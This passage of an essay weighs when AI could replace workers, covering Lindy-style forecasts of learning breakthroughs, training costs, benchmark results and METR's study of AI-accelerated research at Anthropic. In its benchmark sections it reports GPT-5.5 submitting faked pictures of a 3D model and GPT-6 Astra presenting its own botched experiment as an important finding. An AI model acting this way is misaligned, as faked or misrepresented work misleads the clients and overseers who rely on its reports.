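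The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar point about the transformer. Scores on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that researchers use to test language models, improved fairly smoothly from at least 2014, and at roughly the same rate through 2017 and 2018, when the first transformers appeared. Someone looking only at the curve couldn't tell when the transformer was invented. Christiano allows that progress may have been faster after 2017, which would be hard to see because the comparable records begin only around 2013.

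The transformer accounts for much of the measured gain in compute efficiency, but it made little difference at first. Its advantage over LSTMs grows with the amount of computation, and the models of 2017 were small. Developers took years to start using much larger amounts of computation. The transformer also built on earlier work. Researchers had added attention to translation systems three years before, and other components, such as connections that skip layers, came from elsewhere.

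Warm superconductors, another of AI Impacts' cases, had a similar but much larger effect. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the discovery of a new family of materials in 1986, and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A breakthrough in sample efficiency might also start out hardly better than existing methods and then lead to much faster progress.

Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can still produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until 1919, when one could fly far enough and crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Methods for updating a model's weights while it works could likewise improve every year in experiments but be of no use to employers until they rarely damaged older skills. A whole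 group of jobs could then open up to AI at once. Anyone following the experiments, rather than only employment figures, would have seen it coming.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments that progress in AI in particular will jump, and finds none of them convincing. One is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't rule out a jump in AI. Byrnes's guess that the right algorithm could run on one graphics card is a version of the single-algorithm argument.

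Another argument is that a machine must be adequate at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than a person at some parts. AI Impacts replies that people and machines can usually share the work until then, so most of the benefit arrives gradually. That seems right for output, but employment could still fall suddenly, because a firm keeps an employee as long as the machine can't do one essential part of her job.

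### Scott Alexander's Lindy argument

In May 2026, Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) used the timing of past advances to argue that needing a breakthrough is no reason to expect a long wait. Alexander was responding to sceptics who say that LLMs can never become AGI and that the danger is therefore remote. He accepted their first claim for the sake of argument and asked how big the missing idea would have to be. The last advance as big as the transformer was nine years earlier, and the last as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was sixteen years earlier.

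He then applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last such advance was a years ago, then

chance of still waiting after another t years = a / (a + t)

With a = 9, the chance of still waiting after three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance that the advance will have come by then is 25%. After nine years, it is 50%. For an advance as big as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after about 5 years and 50% after about 16. Alexander points out that even the sceptics should therefore give the missing idea a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about when people who think LLMs are enough expect AGI.

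The formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance as big as the transformer, and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. This long tail doesn't weaken Alexander's argument, which is about the early part of the range. But the same calculation would support a sceptic who says there is a fair chance of no such advance before 2050.

### Where the formula comes from

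The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993. Suppose the whole wait will last T years and you look at a random moment during it, when a years have passed. The share of the wait that has passed, a/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait will last at least another t years if T is at least a + t, which means a/T is at most a/(a + t). The chance of that is a/(a + t).

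The physicist Carlton Caves objects that this reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know how long the wait has already lasted. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that once you know a, the random moment drops out of the calculation and everything depends on how long you thought such waits usually last:

chance of still waiting = chance that such a wait exceeds a + t years / chance that it exceeds a years

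This matches Gott's rule only if the chance of a wait exceeding some length is inversely proportional to that length. If the chance were inversely proportional to the square of the length, the median wait for another advance comparable to the transformer would be under four years, and if it were inversely proportional to the square root, 27 years. The historical evidence from AI is too imprecise to show which of these is right.

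Caves concludes that Gott's rule is suitable only for things with no identifiable time scale, and illustrates this with baseball. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won the World Series since 1917, and got a 10% chance that they would win by 2005. Assuming that each of the 30 clubs was equally likely to win each year gave 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second estimate was plainly better because it used some knowledge of how baseball works. Similarly, knowledge of the state of research on learning is a better basis for a forecast than Lindy's Law, which is useful only when nothing better is available.

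The formula may also overestimate the chance of another advance soon after the last one. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of another advance as big by 2026. By Alexander's count, none has come. Under the formula, that outcome had about a one-in-nine chance, so it's mild evidence of overestimation.

Tom Davidson dealt with this fault in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. He started with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after N failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt also fails is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Multiplying these chances over t more years gives the chance that every attempt in that period fails, (N + 1)/(N + 1 + t), which is almost exactly Alexander's formula. When Davidson counted each year since 1956 as a failed attempt at AGI, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejected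 this figure mainly because Laplace's rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year.

If the chance in the first year was 1 in X instead, the formula becomes

chance of still waiting = (N + X − 1) / (N + X − 1 + t)

Assuming a 1 in X chance of success in the first year has about the same effect as having already waited X years longer. Davidson's central choice was X = 300, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4%. An advance as big as the transformer is much easier than AGI, so X should be smaller. If the chance of another such advance within a year had been put at 1 in 10 in 2017, it would take another 6 years to reach a 25% chance and 18 years to reach 50%, twice as long as in Alexander's estimate.

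### The same formula with different starting dates

Alexander's answer depends heavily on what counts as "the last such advance". The table applies his formula to several starting dates to show how much that choice matters, and the results are not forecasts. The last row uses a version of the formula that counts research effort instead of years.

| What starts the clock | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
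|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Description of catastrophic forgetting (1989) | 37 | 12 years | 37 years | 111 years |
| Minsky's statement of credit assignment (1961) | 65 | 22 years | 65 years | 195 years |
| Any of these, if cumulative research effort doubles every 3 years | | About 1 year | About 3 years | About 6 years |

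The early starting dates suit someone who sees the missing advance as the solution to a particular old problem, but using them means counting every year since as a complete failure. In the 65 years since 1961, backpropagation has largely solved the problem of which weights to change, and temporal-difference learning and its successors have solved part of the problem of which actions mattered. Minsky also agreed with Allen Newell's proposal to break a task into subgoals and reward each one, because a bare win or loss seemed to carry too little information to learn from. Developers of language agents are still working on versions of this. Counting from an early date also gives the 1970s, when few people worked on neural networks and computers were extremely slow, the same weight as the 2020s.

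The estimate that counts from 2017 has the opposite fault, because it covers the arrival of any advance as big as the transformer, whatever that advance does. The next one might make models cheaper to run, or better at video, and leave them as slow to learn as before. Alexander's list of landmarks includes training on human feedback in 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. Both changed what AI could do, but neither made models able to learn a job from a few corrections. If one in three advances of that size would fix slow learning, the 25% chance of an advance within three years becomes about an 8% chance of one that fixes it. The one-in-three figure is invented, but the estimate needs some reduction of this kind, and Alexander's argument leaves it out.

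Needing separate breakthroughs in sample efficiency and credit assignment lowers the chance further. If each has an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then is 6%, compared with 25% if one discovery would solve both problems. Under the formula with a = 9, the chance of having both reaches 25% after nine years instead of three.

### Counting effort instead of years

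Discoveries come from people working, so it makes more sense to measure the wait in research effort than in years. The formula then becomes effort so far divided by effort so far plus further effort. If cumulative effort doubles every d years,

chance of still waiting after t years = 1 / 2^(t/d)

If effort doubles every three years, the median wait is three years, and the starting date no longer matters much because most of the effort is recent. The long tail also disappears, leaving about a 10% chance of still waiting after ten years. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's report, similarly noted that if the number of people interested in AI forecasts grows exponentially, the typical such person lives about one doubling time before AI arrives.

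The three-year figure has some support. Submissions to NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025, doubling about every three years. But the number of papers is a crude measure of effort, and most of them have nothing to do with how models could learn from less data. Research on one problem can also grow much faster or slower than the whole field.

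Davidson made the same change. Counting researcher-years raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting the computation that developers used raised it to about 15%. However, if effort has been growing exponentially, past failure becomes harder to explain. If effort doubles every three years, the formula gives a 50% chance of success in every three-year period. Someone who had applied it to catastrophic forgetting since 1989 would have given even odds of a solution about twelve times, and been wrong to expect one each time. Effort surely grew more slowly in the 1990s, which makes this weaker evidence against the formula. When Davidson gave less weight to the versions of the model that had assigned the highest probability to AGI having already arrived, the overall chance fell towards 5–10%.

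### Whether ideas get harder to find

The next advance could take longer if researchers have already found the easy ideas. Alexander argues that growing fields attract enough new researchers to roughly make up for the increasing difficulty, so the time between advances stays about constant. He gives no data for this. The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This supports both sides, since ideas got much harder to find but chips still improved at a steady pace because the industry kept hiring researchers.

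An 18-fold increase over about four decades means each researcher's contribution halved about every ten years. If the same were true of AI while effort doubled every three years, effective effort would double about every 4.3 years, and the median wait in the table's last row would rise from three years to 4.3. But difficulty probably depends on how much people have already discovered rather than how much time has passed, so in a field that grows as fast as AI, it could rise much faster than it did for chips.

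Chips also differ from AI because the chip industry was improving a known kind of product. A missing idea about how to learn might be hard to find mainly because people are looking in the wrong place, in which case ten times as many researchers would help only if some of them looked elsewhere. Alexander thinks AI companies ignore new paradigms as long as scaling works, but would spend a few months trying the proposals they already have if it stopped working. This is plausible if progress visibly stops. But a company could keep raising its benchmark scores and revenue for years with models that still can't learn a job, and never be forced to search for an alternative.

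The next advance may also come from several partial solutions rather than a single breakthrough. Replay, self-distillation, larger context windows and finer credit assignment each solve part of the problem. If together they solve enough of it, historians may later date the advance to one paper from the 2020s, much as they now date backpropagation to 1986. In that case, the first date for the next entry in the table may already have passed, and the remaining delay is the time until a convincing result.

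That last stage has become short. OpenAI showed its first model with long chains of reasoning, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model, and by the end of February Google, Anthropic and xAI had also released reasoning models. By comparison, 26 years passed between the 1986 backpropagation paper and AlexNet. Alexander adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent building larger and larger models, and companies now have the computing power to try a new method at full scale almost immediately.

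RLVR was unusually easy to adopt, though. Developers could apply it to models they had already trained, and customers used the result as before. A method that replaced pretraining would require retraining the largest models from scratch. One that gave every firm its own changing weights would require new ways of running models on shared chips, and new safety tests each time a model learned something. Companies would probably need more than six months to make these changes, even if they agreed on the method immediately.

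## Can AI replace workers without learning as efficiently as people do?

A better learning method could take years to find and adopt, but in the meantime AI companies can try to automate jobs with the inefficient methods they already have. This could work, because a developer pays only once to train a skill into a model and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the student would reach retirement age early in the reading, and even a graduate could work on only one project at a time. A model that needs just as much reading can still be a good investment, because it can finish the reading quickly and then work for millions of customers.

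### What it costs to teach a skill

How much a developer saves depends on how many people would otherwise have to learn the skill. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to reconcile bank statements. It hires 300 experts for 200 hours each at $100 an hour, which costs $6 million. It also has the model make 1,000 attempts at each of 4,000 practice tasks, which costs $4 million at $1 an attempt. An employee learns the same skill in a week, which costs $2,000 in wages and a trainer's time. These prices are invented, but the numbers of experts and attempts fit Patel's description of current training.

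break-even number of employees = $10 million / $2,000 = 5,000

| | Skill used in a million jobs | Skill used by 50 people at one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training the employees | $2 billion | $100,000 |
| Cost of training the model | $10 million | $10 million |
| Model's training cost per job | $10 | $200,000 |

If the employee practises 20 times, the model needs 200,000 times as many attempts. Training the model is still 200 times cheaper than training the employees for the common skill, but 100 times more expensive for the firm's own skill. The firm also couldn't hire 300 experts in its own skill at any price, because only its 50 employees know how it does things.

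The comparison is slightly biased against the model. When employees leave, the firm has to train their replacements, whereas a developer can reuse its examples for the next model. Few skills are entirely specific to one firm, so a firm often needs only to explain how its practice differs from the usual one, and a model can follow that explanation from its context window without extra training. It is harder to explain the knowledge that Patel thinks a shared training run can't include, such as how the parts of an organisation fit together, how to work with its people and what tends to go wrong.

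How much of a job AI can take over by training on common skills therefore depends on how much of the job consists of those skills. Patel points out that the work of bank tellers and travel agents was predictable enough to automate long before modern AI. He says software engineering is one of the jobs in which workers face unfamiliar problems every day.

### Skills that a developer can replay

Even for a common skill, the developer has to be able to arrange practice for the model. Patel argues that a skill must be checkable and also "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Programming is grindable, but using live websites mostly isn't. Developers can instead build replicas of Slack, Gmail and other common applications for models to practise on. This took a great deal of human labour when Patel wrote, but he expected computer use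 to improve quickly once models could build accurate replicas.

The results since then are mixed. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes tests that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published in July. The Center tried using AI models to judge freelance work, and they did badly. Judging requires opening each file in the right professional software and using it as a client would, which was one of the things AI agents did worst. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. Those scores are too low for unattended office work but high for skills that are supposedly hard to train.

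RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, provides some evidence that skills can transfer to new tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on it, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the model has become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. If other training caused this improvement, developers may not need a separate set of experts for every skill. However, simulated tasks are easy to repeat, and Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out training on similar tasks.

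Patel's harder cases are winning in court, trading profitably and building a company. He asks whether a model trained on enough checkable tasks could have improved on Lyndon Johnson's own judgement about how to win his 1948 Senate race, or turned $100 million into SpaceX after 2002. He thinks this would be an open question even if companies raised spending on practice environments from billions of dollars to a trillion. But hardly any employees could do these things either. A junior litigator mostly researches and drafts, and learns from a supervisor's corrections long before any verdict.

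AI is already improving at that part of legal work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which a model must find the relevant facts in several documents and produce work that meets every requirement. A model scores zero if it invents a citation or makes another serious factual error. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. But each assignment comes with a detailed brief, so a person has already decided what the client needs.

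In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are about to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick says he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before the business took any money, partly because he doubted the model could manage the sales and marketing. He thinks a few hours of human work a week might have been enough to make a real attempt. The experiment shows that a model can plan a business without having run one, but it ended before the stage where Patel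 expects poor learning to matter.

### Freelance projects and staff work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 paid projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects took people a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5. Professionals compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

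When the test came out in October 2025, the best AI produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November 2026, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. AI did best at audio, images, reports and organising data. It had most trouble with projects whose files had to agree with one another, such as the drawings and 3D model of a house.

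Fable 5.2 did this without getting to know any of the clients, which is strong evidence that AI can do a good deal of paid work without learning on the job. But human freelancers also often start a commission without knowing the client and finish it within days, so they may benefit less than employees do from knowledge built up over time. The test also leaves out conversations with clients and projects that last for months.

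Running costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle. In July the Center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If Fable 5.2 spent that much every time, its 41.3% success rate would put the cost of each acceptable result at about $363. The freelancers' average price was about $600, though the median was $200. The client would still have to find out which four projects in ten were good enough, and AI can't yet do this reliably. 新智元 reports that AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakery only by opening the model.

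OpenAI's GDPval is a similar test of professional work, and GDPval v2, its internal successor, uses longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on v2 than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% less. The gain shows progress, but not how many of the projects a client would accept. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis objects to tests like GDPval that choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few valuable fields. Its own test leaves out government and property, which makes sense for tracking the most advanced models but makes the test less useful for judging when AI could replace workers in general.

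Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported about 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

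The requirements that a model still fails may be the hardest ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the work is 65% of the way to automation. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about the models. When Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style and had to design a chart, it included too much information. A new employee might make either mistake, but probably wouldn't repeat it for long after being corrected. Better learning would help models avoid repeating mistakes, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the first bad experiment.

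Epoch removed one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task, which did not require a breakthrough in learning.

### METR's longer tasks

METR's results are the most favourable to AI. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the task's length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

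The rate of doubling is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, a horizon measured at 27 hours would really be 12 or 62 hours. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

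METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but a 27-hour horizon for checkable work is weak evidence of how long they can work when nobody has defined success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

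### Why company data show shorter horizons

Records from AI companies suggest much shorter time horizons than benchmark scores do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

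METR expected some difference. The people it timed were generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's agents take on the work of researchers, many of whom are such specialists. Even dividing the benchmark estimates by ten leaves them three or four times too long.

OpenAI's own figures suggest what else is going on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks in two ranges of length, which is just enough to fit a curve of the kind METR uses:

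log[p / (1 − p)] = b × log₂(H / L)

Here p is the chance of success, L is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon. The log on the left is the natural logarithm, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the two ranges stand for tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the results are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
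| b | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly changed, because the curve became flatter. In March the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, and in October it was an eighth. The fit is crude, since it uses only two points per month, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the measured range. Still, the October figure agrees with Naam's, which he calculated from more detailed data.

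A tenfold correction to METR's 27 hours gives 2.7 hours, close to the 2.2 hours in the table. METR and OpenAI may therefore disagree less about the task length at which AI succeeds half the time than about how often it fails at short tasks. Something other than length seems to cause many of those failures. Similarly, in the Remote Labor Index, the hours a freelance project takes a person don't predict whether AI will succeed at it.

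At OpenAI, agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. The low figure for code fits poorly with Patel's account, since programming is the standard example of a skill that models can practise endlessly. Writing this code may be unusual enough to count as a firm-specific skill, or the code may be hard to test without many chips. But if OpenAI can't train a model to work on its own systems, other firms will probably find it harder to train models to work on theirs.

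Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The table overstates progress if researchers have learned to give agents more suitable tasks, and understates it if they now trust agents with harder ones. Google has published figures for only one period, so they don't show a trend.

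Another reply to Naam is that exponential growth soon closes even a large gap. At METR's doubling rate, a hundredfold gap would close in about two years. But employers usually need reliability well above 50%, and the 80% horizon in the table would take about 19 months to double. At that pace, the same gap would take more than ten years to close. Seven months of data can't support a forecast that far ahead, but they show that METR's doubling rate may not apply to work that requires high reliability.

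Reliability matters because jobs consist of many tasks. An agent that does ten tasks a week, each with an independent 80% chance of success, completes all ten in only 11% of weeks. People make mistakes too, but they often notice them. Fable 5.2 could fix problems with the taste and style of its work in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out. TechRadar reports that work from OpenAI's agents that looks finished can need substantial correction.

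### Sudden or gradual gains

Workers will get less warning if AI masters one kind of task after another in quick surges than if it improves gradually at everything. METR's work suggested that AI improves in surges, with models going from almost never completing a task to almost always completing it within a few years. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) announced a study that challenges this view.

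Progress looks gradual in OpenAI's figures because agents improved about equally on the shorter and longer tasks. Between March and October, their success rates rose by 23 and 22 percentage points, respectively. Progress on the Remote Labor Index looks more like a surge. In April, MIT FutureTech wrote that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, but by November the best model failed at 59%.

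Both patterns could come from the same improvement. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit until a client would accept the whole project, so a steadily improving AI can fail for years and then start passing many projects at once. The same is true of Epoch's tasks, where 65% and 95% both count as failures. A person supervising the work would notice the improvement long before then because there would be less to correct, but someone who only counted the tasks AI had taken over might miss it.

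### From capability to replacement

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, some people start using the products, and organisations change how they work. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has not really started even in software, where programmers adopted AI early.

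His main example is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove machines throughout the building by belts and gears. Owners first replaced only the engine with an electric one, which didn't work well. The large gains came after they spread electric power around the building and arranged the machines to suit an assembly line. This also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and the change took 40 years.

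Narayanan compares the failed first attempt to the idea of AI as a drop-in replacement for workers. The comparison fits current AI well, since today's systems do some tasks very well but need people to organise the rest. But firms could use a true drop-in remote worker without redesigning the work, so a 40-year delay would be hard to explain. The history of electricity is therefore better evidence that AI won't soon fit into existing jobs than that firms would be slow to use AI that did. Narayanan accepts that his framework might stop applying if AI began to improve itself rapidly, but he maintains that even then people would not lose their jobs all at once.

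OpenAI is an early example of fast adoption. In October each of its researchers ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Both questions were hypothetical, and OpenAI was still hiring. Staff time recorded on safety research rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new recruits.

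A firm can also cut jobs before AI can do any one of them completely. If AI takes over 80% of the work of ten analysts, the remaining work adds up to two full-time jobs, so in principle the firm could dismiss eight people. In practice it might need to keep more than two, because an analyst may know why a customer pays late only from having prepared the reports herself. If AI prepares the reports instead, the remaining analysts could lose the knowledge that made them useful. An AI that learned on the job could acquire that knowledge too, so AI's slow learning protects some jobs even when AI does most of the tasks.

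Cheaper work may also increase demand. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, because AI makes each of them more productive. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours. But this doesn't show whether freelancers as a group are getting more work, and those who used to be paid for short texts or logos may not be qualified for the larger projects.

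## Can AI speed up the search for better learning methods?

Many forecasters who give early dates for AI replacing human workers are counting on AI to do most of the research needed to find a better learning method. They expect AI to speed up research by taking over much of the work at AI companies, and they expect this to lead to a method that learns from about as little data as a person needs. AI could then use that method to learn the jobs that current training can't teach it.

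AI research has to be automated with today's inefficient learning methods, because efficient ones don't exist yet. It may still be one of the easiest jobs to teach with these methods, because the companies that train the models also employ the people who do the research. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a company can watch its models fail at real research tasks, write tests for those tasks and build practice around them. AI companies don't give the same attention to the work of a hotel chain's accounts department.

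Even so, Forethought's author thinks that a lack of data could significantly delay automating research. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers choose their experiments. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to other tasks, a company might have to record its researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of their work.

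### METR's investigation at Anthropic

AI can speed up research long before it does all the work. On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, their access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and data efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews.

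METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because METR included new, unreleased models.

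METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would therefore multiply the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic credited human research rather than AI assistance for the gains in Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*.

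Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this may soon change. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and individual speed-ups don't speed up the whole company equally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that the eightfold figure still implies individuals became more than twice as fast.

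Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement. They also can't check the figures on data efficiency, which would be better evidence than any benchmark of whether models now learn from less data.

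METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computation or data would stop progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

### Faster benchmarks and new ideas

The search for new ways to learn may have sped up much less than the rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores. METR warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company can also raise its scores without a new idea, by using AI to write thousands of practice tasks, clean up training text, fix bugs and tune settings.

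A new idea can also make scores rise faster. Epoch AI found in April that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, mostly because of reasoning models, whose training method people developed. So we can't tell from faster-rising scores whether researchers are having better ideas or carrying out familiar ones more quickly.

Benchmarks might steer automated research away from a better learner. A network that learned from as little text as a person reads would know far less than a model trained on the whole internet, so its first version would score badly. An AI running experiments to raise benchmark scores would probably abandon that network.

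On the other hand, testing ideas takes a lot of routine work. People who compete to train small language models faster told METR that they spend most of their time on ideas that fail. One estimated that it took about 20 hours of tinkering before a successful change showed any promise. If AI can test and rule out the failures overnight, people can try more ideas, even if AI never has a good one. So AI is probably speeding up conceptual discovery too, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

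### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. It allows a direct comparison between human and AI researchers. Between May 2024 and April 2026, entrants set 82 records, at least one of them with an AI-generated change, and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

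METR (2026) used the contest to measure an agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget beyond which a person would achieve more improvement than the agent for the same money. METR concluded that people need roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement, which is about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based the 16-hour figure on interviews with two leading contributors and on an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record.

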